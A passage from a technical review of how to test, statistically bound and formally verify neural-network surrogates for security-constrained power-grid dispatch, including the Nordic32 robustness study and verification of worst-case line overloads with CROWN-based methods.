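error ≤ ε / (1 − L)

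Here ε is the network's largest error on the intact grid, and L is the factor by which each round shrinks differences. If L is 2/3, the final error can be three times ε. The bound requires the network's error to stay within ε for every input in the range, which an average over test cases cannot establish. It also assumes that the same iteration with an exact solver would reach the true voltages. A network returns voltages for any input, so the iteration's convergence is not evidence that the real grid has a solution.

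The speed advantage is doubtful too. On a 118-bus grid, the network took 0.22 milliseconds per outage on a GPU, compared with about 0.5 milliseconds for the Newton-Raphson solver in the same paper. But Hunkemöller and colleagues report that LightSim2Grid took 0.047 milliseconds on the same grid, using one processor core. An operator using such a network could check its predicted voltages against the AC power flow equations for the grid without the lost line. A large mismatch would show that the prediction was wrong, and a few Newton-Raphson iterations could then correct it.

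### When the surrogate and the checker share their mistakes

An exact check catches the surrogate's errors, but not errors in the grid model. Park and Van Hentenryck's training loss calculates overloads from PTDFs and LODFs, and a DC check would normally use the same matrices. Suppose the operator's records give lines 1-2 and 2-3 of the triangle a limit of 170 MW when the real limit is 150 MW. A surrogate trained on those records learns to return 170 MW for bus 1, and a check that uses the same records passes it. If line 1-3 then fails, both remaining lines are 20 MW over their real limit. The omission of the 92 kV network in 2011 was also an error in the grid model.

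The check should therefore use different information from the surrogate's training where possible. It can use AC equations even if the surrogate was trained on DC flows, take ratings directly from the equipment owners' current data, and take the grid layout from control-room measurements rather than the training files. Comparing calculated flows on the intact grid with metered flows will also expose many errors in the layout or reactances. It won't reveal a wrong rating or a missing outage, so someone has to review those separately.

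A learned checker can fail on the same cases as the surrogate. Suppose a surrogate returns an insecure dispatch 10% of the time and a checker misses 2% of insecure dispatches. If their errors are independent, 0.2% of all dispatches are insecure and pass the check. If both networks learned from the same data and do badly in the same rare conditions, the figure could be as high as 10%.

Published miss rates may not apply to a surrogate's output. Christianson and colleagues tested their networks on dispatches from an exact solver that ignored outages. A surrogate trained for security returns dispatches close to the secure limit, where a few megawatts determine whether a dispatch is secure. An ordinary network would therefore probably miss more than 1% to 3% of the insecure ones.

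## Testing on sampled grid conditions, including ones unlike the training data

The check catches insecure dispatches as they arise, but a buyer needs to know beforehand how many to expect, because each one must be replaced within minutes. A test estimates this number by running the surrogate on sampled grid conditions and checking every dispatch. The estimate holds only if operating conditions resemble the samples, and errors can grow many times over when they don't.

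### Running the test

1. Draw conditions from the ranges in the specification: loads, costs, ratings, available generators and lines in service. None of them should come from the training set.
2. Run the surrogate on each condition and check the dispatch against every listed outage.
3. For each insecure dispatch, run an exact solver with hard limits to find out whether a secure one existed.
4. Record the worst overload for each condition, with the line and the outage.

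Step 3 is slow, but it is only necessary for the failures. The other steps take about a second per condition with DC flows, so a large test is practical.

The supplier should not have the test conditions in advance. If a developer retrains the surrogate after seeing its failures and then repeats the test on the same conditions, passing is no longer good evidence of how the surrogate will perform on new conditions.

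### Which numbers to report

Suppose three surrogates each produce 1,000 dispatches for a grid with 10,000 post-outage flows to check. The numbers are invented.

| Surrogate | Insecure dispatches | Overloads in each | Mean overload over all flows | Flows within limits | Dispatches secure against every outage | Worst overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | one of 5 MW | 0.0002 MW | 99.996% | 60% | 5 MW |
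| B | 10 | twenty of 10 MW | 0.0002 MW | 99.998% | 99% | 10 MW |
| C | 10 | one of 200 MW | 0.0002 MW | 99.9999% | 99% | 200 MW |

All three surrogates have the same mean overload, which looks negligible, but surrogate A fails in four intervals out of ten. Surrogate C has the largest share of flows within limits, but its rare overloads could start a cascade. The specification therefore requires both the share of secure dispatches, which distinguishes A from the other two, and the worst overload, which distinguishes B from C.

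Published results show the same pattern. In *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Arowolo and Cremer (2025) tested a surrogate on a 2,000-bus grid without further outages. Its dispatches cost within 0.01% of the optimum, and its average line overload was about 0.0085 MVA (at the usual 100 MVA per unit), but its worst overload was 384 MVA.

Tests should also report each overload both as a percentage of the line's rating and in megawatts. The percentage indicates how dangerous the overload is. A 20 MW overload is 1% of the rating of a 2,000 MW line, which may tolerate it for hours, but 33% of the rating of a 60 MW line, which protection equipment may disconnect in seconds. The megawatt figure is a better, though still rough, guide to how much generation the operator has to move. If moving 1 MW between the available generators takes only 0.05 MW off the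 line, removing a 6 MW overload means moving 120 MW.

*PGLearn* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) recommends reporting the distance from each prediction to the nearest feasible solution, the mean, maximum and total violation, and the share of constraints violated. Its list omits the share of dispatches with no violations.

Some benchmarks combine different kinds of error into one score. *LUMINA* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds up the sizes of the power-balance errors and the line overloads, divides by the square root of the number of buses, and averages over the test cases. This score is useful for ranking training methods, but the same overload counts half as much on a 2,000-bus grid as on a 500-bus one, and readers can't recover the number of insecure dispatches from the score.

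### Tests where no line is near its limit

If every line in the triangle could carry 300 MW, no dispatch could overload a line, because the load is only 300 MW. Even a surrogate that picked outputs at random would then pass every test of line limits.

Arowolo and Cremer tested four neural networks on standard test grids. On the 14-bus grid, none of the networks overloaded a line in any of three datasets, although the worst network's dispatches were up to 3.8% away from the optimal cost. On the 57-bus grid, there were no overloads in two of the datasets. In the third, which also varies generator costs and line parameters, one network's worst overload was about 36 MVA.

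Even a large grid can be easy to secure at night, when loads are low. A test should therefore report how many conditions had a post-outage limit that restricted the cheapest dispatch, and score those separately. One way to find them is to compute the cheapest dispatch without post-outage limits, then check whether it violates any. If it passes in 95% of conditions, a surrogate that also passes in 95% may have learned nothing about security.

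### What a clean test proves

Suppose a surrogate produces no insecure dispatch in n independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 5,000 tests, the bound is 0.06%. A year has 105,120 five-minute intervals, so a surrogate that passed every test could still produce up to about 63 insecure dispatches a year. For the 1,000 test cases per grid that Park and Van Hentenryck used, the bound would be about 314 a year, even if every dispatch had been secure. Lowering the bound to one a year would take about 315,000 tests without a failure, or under four days of computing at one second each.

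A test with a few failures is still useful, but the failures raise the bound. With one failure in 5,000, the bound is about 0.095%, or 100 insecure dispatches a year.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and drawn from the conditions the surrogate will operate under. Five thousand consecutive intervals cover only 17 days, and neighbouring intervals are nearly identical. If each day effectively counts as one sample, a test with no failures shows only that the surrogate fails on fewer than about 16% of days.

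Failures may also cluster. If they all occur in the 1% of hours with the heaviest load, a random test of 5,000 conditions contains only about 50 from those hours, and the bound for them is nearly 6%. Jin and colleagues found that surrogate errors generally rise with total load, so heavily loaded hours should have a large separate sample.

The bound also covers only how often the surrogate fails, not how badly. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* warns that sampling may miss the rare inputs that cause the most severe violations, and only a proof over all inputs can rule out such violations.

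### Conformal prediction and related guarantees

Conformal prediction turns test results into a bound on the size of the next error, without any assumption about how the surrogate works. For overloads it could go like this:

1. Run the surrogate on 999 conditions that it did not train on.
2. Record the worst post-outage overload for each, as a negative number if every line had room to spare.
3. Sort the results and take the 990th smallest. Suppose it is 4 MW.
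4. The worst overload in the next condition is then at most 4 MW with a probability of at least 99%.

In the triangle, the operator could subtract 4 MW from every predicted output at bus 1 and add it at bus 3. At least 99% of dispatches would then be secure, for an extra $120 an hour. On a real grid, no single adjustment relieves every line, so the bound is harder to use. A 1% failure rate would also still mean about 1,050 insecure dispatches a year.

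The 99% is also an average over all the sets of 999 conditions the operator could have drawn. An unlucky set gives a bound that fails more often. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization (2025)* connects this average to known results on the probability of violating a constraint, and derives stronger guarantees that also account for unlucky sets. *SAVER (2024)* uses a guarantee of this stronger kind to calculate how many samples a developer needs in order to show, with a chosen confidence, that a neural network meets a constraint with a chosen probability.

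All the conformal guarantees above require the calibration conditions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees (2025)* states this assumption. It fails whenever a line goes out for maintenance, a new wind farm opens or summer demand exceeds anything in the calibration set. The same paper uses a variant that calibrates separately within categories. An operator could use it to calibrate peak hours separately, so that a low failure rate at night does not offset a high one at 6 p.m.

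Little published work applies these methods to the security of a surrogate's dispatch. *Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction (2025)* concerns cost rather than line limits. *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations (2026)* reports how often constraints held on a 5-bus system, but does not use a dispatch surrogate. The nearest match is probably *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift (2026)*, which addresses changing conditions, but for a contingency screener rather than a dispatch surrogate. For now, buyers who want a statistical guarantee on overloads will probably have to calculate it from their own tests.

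### The Nordic32 study

Popli, Davoodi and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test of changed conditions on a security-constrained problem, in *On the robustness of machine-learnt proxies for security constrained optimal power flow*. They used a version of Nordic32, a model of the Swedish transmission grid, with 60 buses and 22 loads. For each of nine datasets, they used an exact solver to find about 10,000 preventive AC dispatches that were secure against 33 line outages and 19 generator outages. For each dataset, they then trained a neural network on 80% of the cases and tested it on the remaining 20% and on test cases from other datasets.

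In the base dataset, overall demand varied between 60% and 100% of its peak. Each load also had its own random variation, with a standard deviation of 7%, and its power factor (the ratio of real to apparent power) varied by 2%. The other datasets each changed something:

- **Load distribution.** One dataset kept the power factors constant. Another also removed the individual variation, so that all loads rose and fell together.
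- **Power factors.** Their variation rose from 2% to 5%.
- **Costs.** Four gas-fired generators and imports from Norway cost two to three times as much.
- **Topology.** One line was out of service, either in the south near the main north-south corridor or in the far north. Both lines had a limit of 175 MVA.
- **Generators online.** One generator was off, with a capacity of either 720 or 965 MW.

Popli and colleagues scored the predictions for each generator output by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The results below are for the neural network trained on the base dataset. Each mean includes only the outputs that scored between 0 and 1, and the number in brackets is how many of the 23 outputs did.

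| What differed from the training data | Mean R², real power | Mean R², reactive power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.973 (22) | 0.927 (23) |
| All loads moved together, constant power factors | 0.992 (22) | 0.975 (22) |
| Power factors varied more | 0.761 (13) | 0.559 (14) |
| Gas and imports cost more | 0.760 (13) | 0.625 (13) |
| Southern line out | 0.688 (10) | 0.423 (7) |
| Northern line out | 0.909 (23) | 0.803 (21) |
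| 720 MW generator off | 0.942 (17) | 0.814 (19) |
| 965 MW generator off | 0.852 (17) | 0.564 (19) |

The mean scores make the network look more accurate than it is because they exclude its worst predictions. With the southern line out, more than half of the real-power outputs scored too badly to be included. An outage of the northern line, which had the same capacity, reduced accuracy much less, so a line's capacity doesn't reliably show which outages need testing.

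Training on the simplest data gave the best test score but some of the worst results elsewhere. The network trained on loads that all moved together scored 0.999 on its own test set, with a typical error of 2 MW for the Norwegian imports. On the base dataset, its score fell to 0.828 and the error rose to 113 MW. This network would have seemed the better surrogate if it had been tested only on data like its own.

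The changes in cost, topology and generators test something different from the changes in load, because the network's only inputs were the real and reactive power of the 22 loads. For the same loads, it returned the same dispatch even if a line was out or gas had become expensive, and it would have assigned power to a generator that was off. More training data of the same kind could not have fixed this, but a network that also took costs, line status and generator availability as inputs might have done much better. The power-factor result is stronger evidence of poor generalisation, because changing the power factor did change the network's inputs.

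The study measured errors in generator outputs, not overloads after an outage, so a buyer can't tell from it how many dispatches would have been insecure. Still, an error of 113 MW is large on a grid with 175 MVA lines.

Popli and colleagues also compared 16 earlier studies and found that most had neglected most of these factors. They recommend that researchers:

- vary all five factors explicitly when they generate data
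- cover the combinations of real and reactive demand well
- build separate datasets for layouts that change the dispatch a lot
- use grid operators' archived measurements to make simulated data more realistic.

Repeating the tests with a method based on decision trees led to the same conclusions, which suggests that the problem comes more from the data than from the type of model.

### Newer public datasets

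According to Klamkin and colleagues, most researchers still generate test loads by varying each load independently. On a large grid, these variations mostly cancel out. If 673 equal loads each vary by up to 20%, their total stays within about 1% of its average in 95% of cases. A surrogate can therefore pass thousands of such tests without being checked at the high total demand of a busy evening.

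PGLearn, a public collection from Klamkin and colleagues, avoids this by first scaling all the loads together, over a range such as 70% to 110% of the reference level, and then varying each one by up to 20%. It holds more than 10 million solved cases, including a simulated year for grids modelled on Texas and the US Midwest. Its test sets contain only cases that the solvers could solve, so they don't test how a surrogate behaves when no feasible dispatch exists. It changes the grid layout only by removing a single line or generator, whereas operators switch several lines at once and rearrange substations.

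The choice of dataset can determine whether a neural network appears to respect line limits. Arowolo and Cremer trained and tested the same type of network on two datasets for the same 2,000-bus grid. Its predictions caused no line overloads on OPFData, where loads vary independently, but the worst overload on a more varied dataset was over 3,900 MVA.

They also tested their surrogate, trained only on intact grids, on grids with one element missing. This tests a new dispatch after an outage, not preventive security. The average cost gap stayed below 3% on two datasets but reached 6.9% on the more varied one, for a 118-bus grid. Adding just 100 of the most expensive outage cases to the training data reduced that gap to 1.4%. A few well-chosen difficult cases can evidently reduce the cost gap substantially, but this does not show that fewer lines were overloaded.

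Moving to an unfamiliar grid is harder still. After training on grids of up to 500 buses, the same surrogate had a cost gap of 57% on a 2,000-bus grid. Further training on a small sample from that grid reduced the gap to 0.5%.

Neural networks that calculate AC power flows, and so might serve as checkers, have similar trouble. *PF∆* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 859,800 cases with up to two elements missing, some of them close to voltage collapse. Networks trained only on the intact grid did poorly once elements were missing. Training with one element missing improved results for cases with either one or two missing. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2026) tried to transfer such networks from grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses to one of 500. Randomly varying the lines' electrical parameters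 in training cut the error by up to 55%. Training on all three small grids did no better than training on the best one, and fell well short of training on the 500-bus grid itself.

A surrogate can fail even on a grid it was trained on if the data file is arranged differently. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Nair (2026) rewrote grid files in 13 ways that leave the electrical problem unchanged, such as listing the buses in another order or splitting one generator into two smaller ones. All 17 configurations they tested gave different answers for at least six of the rewrites. Fifteen were untrained networks, used to test the designs themselves, and the other two were trained models that anyone can download. For one of the trained models, reordering the rows typically changed the cost of the predicted dispatch by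 23%.

The buyer should therefore test with files from its own control-room software, and run some conditions in several formats. Peng and Nair point out that running one condition in several formats gives repeated measurements of a single case. For the zero-failure bound, 5,000 conditions run in ten formats still count as 5,000 samples, not 50,000.

### Inputs that training often holds fixed

Suppose a surrogate for the triangle was trained only on changes in load, and always returns 150 MW from each generator when the load is 300 MW. Each row changes one input other than the load.

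| Input | Change | Best secure dispatch (bus 1, bus 3) | Effect of keeping 150 MW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in service | Line 1-2 out for maintenance | 220 MW, 80 MW | Wastes $2,100 an hour |
| Generator availability | Bus 3 limited to 130 MW | None | Bus 3 falls 20 MW short |
| Line ratings | Lines 1-2 and 2-3 fall to 140 MW | 140 MW, 160 MW | 10 MW overload if line 1-3 fails |
| Costs | Bus 1 rises to $60/MWh | 0 MW, 300 MW | Wastes $1,500 an hour |

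In the first row, removing line 1-2 raises the secure output of bus 1. With that line out, losing line 1-3 disconnects bus 1 completely, so its power cannot overload the path through bus 2. The generator at bus 3 then supplies the whole load.

In this example, a surrogate that ignores a change in cost only wastes money, because line limits don't depend on cost. A surrogate that takes costs as an input could do worse, because an unfamiliar price may shift its prediction in any direction, including toward an insecure dispatch. The test therefore has to vary every input in the table, together with the loads, across the range in the specification.

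### Detecting untested conditions during operation

The specification forbids using the surrogate outside its tested range, so the control-room software has to detect when current conditions fall outside that range. For part of this check, the software can simply look up the current combination of in-service lines and generators in a list of tested combinations, and compare every load, rating and cost with the lowest and highest values tested.

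These comparisons miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose two neighbouring towns each draw 100 MW on average, with a standard deviation of 10 MW and a correlation of 0.95, so that their loads nearly always rise and fall together. Loads of 110 and 90 MW are each well within range, but the combination is very rare. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

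Here x contains the current inputs, μ contains their averages in the test set, and Σ contains their covariances, which describe how they vary together. D is about 1 for loads of 110 and 110 MW, and 6.3 for loads of 110 and 90 MW.

Conformal calibration can set the alarm threshold. With distances for 999 separate conditions of the tested kind, a threshold at the 990th smallest distance will flag about 1% of ordinary conditions. The covariance calculation needs more test conditions than inputs, and the surrogate for the 6,515-bus grid has 5,041 inputs. On a large grid, it may be more practical to apply the calculation to a few dozen totals, such as the load in each region and the power flowing between regions, although this can miss an odd pattern within one region.

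A detector also has to monitor quantities that the surrogate does not take as inputs. In the Nordic32 tests, the loads with a line out came from the same distribution as those in the base dataset, so a detector that monitored only the surrogate's 44 inputs would have raised no alarm, even when the southern line was out.

Another option is to train several surrogates from different random starting weights and flag any grid condition for which their dispatches differ widely. Agreement is weaker evidence, since none of the surrogates would account for a missing line if their inputs didn't include line status.

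No detector recognises every unfamiliar condition, so the operator should also count the dispatches that fail the check. If the true failure rate were 0.06% and intervals were independent, the probability of three or more failures in one day would be below one in a thousand. Intervals usually aren't independent, and three failures in a row may share a cause. Either way, the operator should stop relying on the test result until someone has found the cause and added similar conditions to the test.

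## Proving a bound on the worst overload

Testing a surrogate covers only the sampled grid conditions, so it can miss the load that causes the worst overload. Verification covers every input in a stated range and proves an upper limit on the overload, called a verified bound. Researchers have proved such bounds on grids with hundreds of buses, but nearly always for the intact grid. The main published study of line limits after an outage used a grid with four buses.

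### The search as an optimisation problem

Once training ends, a network is a fixed formula, so finding its worst overload is an optimisation problem. With DC flows, for a lost line l and a remaining line k, it reads:

- maximise |Fₖ + LODFₖₗFₗ| − Rₖ
- over all loads d in the stated range
- where the network computes the generator outputs g from d
- and the PTDFs give the flows F from g and d

A negative maximum proves that no load in the range can overload line k after that outage. A positive maximum is the worst overload, and the solution includes the load that causes it. The problem resembles the SCOPF, except that it optimizes over the loads instead of the generator outputs.

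The flows are linear in g and d, so the difficulty comes from the neural network, which consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a sum z of its inputs with fixed weights and passes z through an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU). ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so each ReLU unit is either on or off.

Suppose the load at bus 3 of the triangle can be anywhere from 260 to 320 MW, and a very small network sets the output of bus 1:

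g = 146 + 0.4 ReLU(d − 300) − 0.3 ReLU(d − 305)

Bus 3 generates the rest. The possible loss of line 1-3 still caps g at 150 MW. Generator outages do not lower this cap, because even if bus 1 had to serve all 320 MW, line 1-3 would carry 213 MW, within its limit of 220 MW. The task is therefore to prove that g never exceeds 150 MW.

### Encoding each unit as a binary choice

A mixed-integer solver can represent a ReLU exactly. Let L and U be the lowest and highest values that z can take, with L below zero and U above it. Let a be the unit's output and b a binary variable:

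- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ U b
- a ≤ z − L(1 − b)

If b is 0, the first and third conditions force a to be 0, and the second requires z to be zero or negative. If b is 1, the second and fourth conditions force a to equal z, and the first requires z to be zero or positive. The solver can therefore treat the whole network as linear constraints plus one binary variable per unit.

The triangle's network has two units and so four combinations:

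| First unit | Second unit | Loads that allow this (MW) | Highest output at bus 1 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 260 to 300 | 146 |
| On | Off | 300 to 305 | 148 |
| On | On | 305 to 320 | 149.5 |
| Off | On | None | – |

The worst case is 149.5 MW, at a load of 320 MW. The surrogate is secure at every load in the range, with a margin of at least 0.5 MW.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, first applied this encoding to power systems. They used it on networks that label a grid condition safe or unsafe by criteria that included N-1 security. Their proofs show that the label stays the same for every condition close to a given one, but they don't bound the flow on any line.

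A network with 150 units has 2¹⁵⁰ on/off combinations. Solvers rule out most of them in bulk, but solution times can still rise steeply with network size. Tight values of L and U help a lot. If the solver can prove that z never crosses zero, the unit is always on or always off and needs no binary variable.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Interval propagation is the quickest way to bound a network's output. It passes a range through the network one layer at a time. If every input lies within r of its midpoint m, a weighted sum with weights w and constant c lies between

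w·m + c − |w|·r and w·m + c + |w|·r

and the ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with 0. In the triangle, d is 290 ± 30 MW. The first unit's sum lies between −40 and 20, so its output is between 0 and 20. The second unit's output is between 0 and 15. The highest g that these ranges allow is 146 + 0.4 × 20 − 0.3 × 0 = 154 MW.

That is above the cap, so the proof fails even though the surrogate is secure. The bound combines the first unit's output at a load of 320 MW with the second unit's output at a load below 305 MW, and no single load produces both. The intervals bound each unit separately, without accounting for the fact that both receive the same load.

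CROWN, a method that many verifiers build on, keeps track of it by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of numbers. When L is negative and U is positive, a ReLU's output satisfies

αz ≤ a ≤ U(z − L) / (U − L)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier substitutes these lines into the later layers until it has a linear function of the load, whose maximum over a range is easy to find. To bound g from above, it needs the upper line for the first unit, (d − 260)/3, and the lower line for the second, because the second has a negative weight:

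g ≤ 146 + 0.4 (d − 260)/3 − 0.3α (d − 305)

With α = 0, the proven bound is still 154 MW. Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for the slope that gives the tightest one, a refinement called α-CROWN. Here the best slope is 4/9, which makes the two terms in d cancel and leaves a bound of 152 MW at every load. This is tighter but still above the cap.

### Splitting the range

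Branch-and-bound splits the range into pieces and bounds each one separately. Splitting the triangle's loads at 305 MW gives:

- **260 to 305 MW.** The second unit is always off. The upper line for the first unit reaches 5 at a load of 305 MW, so g is at most 146 + 0.4 × 5 = 148 MW.
- **305 to 320 MW.** Both units are always on, so the network is exactly linear: g = 117.5 + 0.1d. Its maximum is 149.5 MW.

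The larger of the two, 149.5 MW, is a proved bound for the whole range, and it happens to equal the true worst case. Interval bounds with the same split would still give 154 MW for the upper piece. Near 320 MW, they would need pieces no more than about 1.7 MW wide to fall below the cap.

A few splits are enough for one load, but with hundreds of loads, splitting each range in half even once would create far too many pieces. Verifiers therefore choose splits carefully and discard each piece as soon as they prove it safe. They can also split on whether a unit is on or off, which for the triangle's second unit is equivalent to splitting the load at 305 MW. The best-known verifier, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a GPU, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

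These verifiers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the overload ever exceeds 10 MW. To get a bound, the user repeats the question with different thresholds in a binary search. If the verifier runs out of time on one of them, the lowest threshold already proved is still a valid bound, but it may be far above the true worst case.

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of an annual competition for these programs, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that broke it. One set of 69 problems concerns surrogates for AC dispatch with 22 to 402 inputs, and thermal limits are among the properties to prove. The loads in these problems vary around a case with a known feasible solution, and the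 description mentions no outages.

### How far the worst case exceeds the worst test

Venzke, Qu and colleagues were the first to compute worst-case violations for dispatch surrogates, in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020). They used DC flows and a fixed grid layout, with no outages. For each of seven grids, they solved 100,000 cases in which every load varied independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and trained five networks with three layers of 50 units each. They then solved the mixed-integer problem to find the worst line overload. The figures below are averages over the five networks.

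| Buses | Worst overload in the 100,000 cases (MW) | Computed worst case (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the largest overload in each test case averaged only 1.35 MW, and the largest anywhere in the data was 15.6 MW. The worst case was nearly 33 times that, equal to 12% of the grid's maximum load. On the 57-bus grid, where the sampled data also looked reassuring, the computation found that no load in the range could overload a line.

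The worst cases lay at the edges of the load range, where random samples rarely fall. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If a severe overload required ten of them to be in the top tenth of their ranges at once, only one random sample in ten billion would meet that condition. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the range for three of the grids from 60–100% to 68–92% without retraining, every worst case they computed fell by more than 80%. A developer can therefore reduce these worst cases by training a surrogate on a wider range of loads than the operator will use.

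Some of those corner cases may never happen, because real loads tend to rise and fall together. The method accepts any linear limits on the loads, so an operator could require that the loads of two neighbouring towns stay within, for example, 20 MW of each other. That would tighten the bound, but the control-room software would then have to check in every interval that the limit held.

In 24 of the 35 networks, the worst overload was on a line connected directly to the bus of the slack generator, which absorbs the errors in the other predictions.

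The computation took about five minutes on average on a laptop, most of it spent tightening L and U. One shortcut weakens the guarantee: Venzke and colleagues fixed a unit as permanently on or off if its status never changed in the 100,000 cases, as was true of more than half of the units. Some other load might still switch one of them, so the true worst cases could be higher than the table shows. A strict proof can fix a unit only if its proved range excludes zero.

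### The N-1 proof on a four-bus grid

Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, included line outages in the proof. Instead of writing out the flows after each outage, they gave every line k a binary variable sₖ, which is 1 if the line is in service and 0 if it is out. With M as a large constant, the main conditions are:

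- −M(1 − sₖ) ≤ Fₖ − (θₘ − θₙ)/xₖ ≤ M(1 − sₖ)
- −M sₖ ≤ Fₖ ≤ M sₖ
- Σ sₖ ≥ (number of lines) − 1
- the flows leaving each bus add up to its generation minus its load

If a line is in service, the first condition reduces to the DC flow equation. If it is out, the second condition sets its flow to zero and the first has no effect. The third allows at most one line to be out. The solver searches for the combination of load and outage that leaves the smallest margin between any line's flow and its limit.

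α,β-CROWN had no way to include the constraints on the voltage angles and the power balance at each bus. Chevalier and colleagues therefore moved these constraints into the objective, each with a multiplier that penalises violating it. Any multipliers (non-negative for the inequalities) give a valid lower limit on the remaining room, and gradient steps improve them. Once the limit rises above zero, the proof is complete and the search can stop.

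They tested this on a grid with four buses and four lines, using a surrogate with only four ReLU units. They trained it on up to 1,000 secure dispatches with loads between 0 and 2 per unit, but the proof covered only loads up to 0.1, or 5% of that range. They chose such a small range so that the method would succeed in some cases. They tried six versions of the problem with different line limits. An exact mixed-integer solver showed that the surrogate was secure in all six. The new method proved this in two and was inconclusive in the other four.

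The exact solver took 21 milliseconds on average. One gradient step took 0.053 milliseconds, so a proof that needed 100 steps would take about 5 milliseconds. These steps ran on a single CPU thread rather than a GPU, and Chevalier and colleagues had not yet built the method into α,β-CROWN. They also did not use branching, which would have settled some of the inconclusive cases.

The four failures probably come from the line-status variables. Without branching, each sₖ can take any value between 0 and 1, so the search can spread one outage over several lines, much as the attacker in adversarial training can. A large M also loosens the flow equation of any line that is even slightly out. The resulting worst case may not correspond to any real outage.

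The balance condition can also leave cases out of the proof. If losing a line splits the grid into two parts that don't each balance, no flows satisfy the conditions, so the solver drops that outage from the search without reporting it. It also drops any load for which predicted generation doesn't equal demand, unless one generator makes up the difference. The proof should list the outages it excluded.

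The speedup of more than 100 times in the paper's abstract comes from a separate experiment, on a 300-bus grid without outages. That proof concerned the maximum outputs of 68 generators, with every load free to vary by 25% either way. To check them all in one run, Chevalier and colleagues used the identity

min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y)

Chaining it finds the smallest of any number of margins and takes one extra ReLU per additional margin. α,β-CROWN then found violations in about 6 seconds at the true limits. It could prove that there were none only after the team raised the limits by 20%, and the proof took 18 seconds. A commercial mixed-integer solver had not finished after an hour.

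### Training on verified bounds

Ordinary penalty losses penalize overloads only in the training cases. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* also penalizes an upper bound, computed by CROWN, on the worst overload across the load range. The bound is a formula in the network's weights, so training can reduce it like any other loss.

The paper could bound line flows only for a network that predicts the voltage at every bus. Each line's current is then a linear function of the voltages at its two ends, and the paper bounds the remaining nonlinear steps with linear functions. More commonly, a surrogate predicts generator outputs and an AC power flow solver computes the flows. The paper could not bound line flows for this kind of network because the solver is iterative, so there is no fixed formula to which CROWN can be applied. DC flows avoid this problem because the PTDFs convert generator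 outputs directly into flows.

The team trained each network with and without the new penalty, for loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, and then bounded the worst violations with α,β-CROWN. These are the line-flow results for the voltage-predicting network:

| Buses | Worst in 5,000 tests, standard training | Worst in 5,000 tests, trained on bounds | Verified bound, standard training | Verified bound, trained on bounds |
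|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.96 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 8.25 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 5.28 | 0.71 |
| 793 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 38.33 | 2.12 |

The figures don't convert directly into megawatts, because the paper defines the worst-case line violation as a difference between squared currents and gives no unit for the bounds. The paper describes all of these networks as verified, which here means that their violations have a proved limit. Only the 57-bus network is proved to have no line violations. None of the results includes an outage.

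The figures 38.33 and 2.12 are upper bounds on the worst violation, so the drop between them does not show that the violation itself became 18 times smaller. With standard training on 793 buses, the true worst case could be anywhere from 0.09, the worst violation found in a test, to 38.33, the tightest bound the verifier could prove in five minutes. Training on bounds may have made the surrogate safer, or just easier to analyse. On the 118- and 300-bus grids, the worst violation found in tests rose with this training. A buyer should ask for both the worst violation found in tests and the proven bound, because the true worst case lies between them.

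In the triangle, training can improve the bound without improving security. The surrogate is already secure, but CROWN with a slope of 0 gives a bound of 154 MW. Training could reduce this to 150 MW by lowering the constant in the network from 146 to 142 MW. This would change the dispatch only by moving 4 MW to the expensive generator, at a cost of $120 an hour.

On the real test grids, the extra training added a modest 12% to 42% to the voltage-predicting networks' training time, up to 28 hours for 793 buses. Their dispatch costs stayed within about 4% of the optimum. However, the penalty averages over all equipment, so it can leave a few bad cases. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the bounds on generator violations fell below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but the bound for one generator remained at 10.8%.

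Even the bound of zero on the 57-bus grid does not prove that the real lines stay within their limits. As with CANOS, the predicted voltages imply loads slightly different from the actual ones, and the proof covers only the flows under those implied loads. On average, the implied real-power loads matched the actual ones to 98.4% on the 57-bus grid, but only to 84.9% on the 793-bus grid. Other bounds also remained too high to be useful. On the 793-bus grid, the verifier could not rule out a voltage 0.35 per unit outside its limits, about a third of the normal voltage.

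### Proofs about cost or about the optimum

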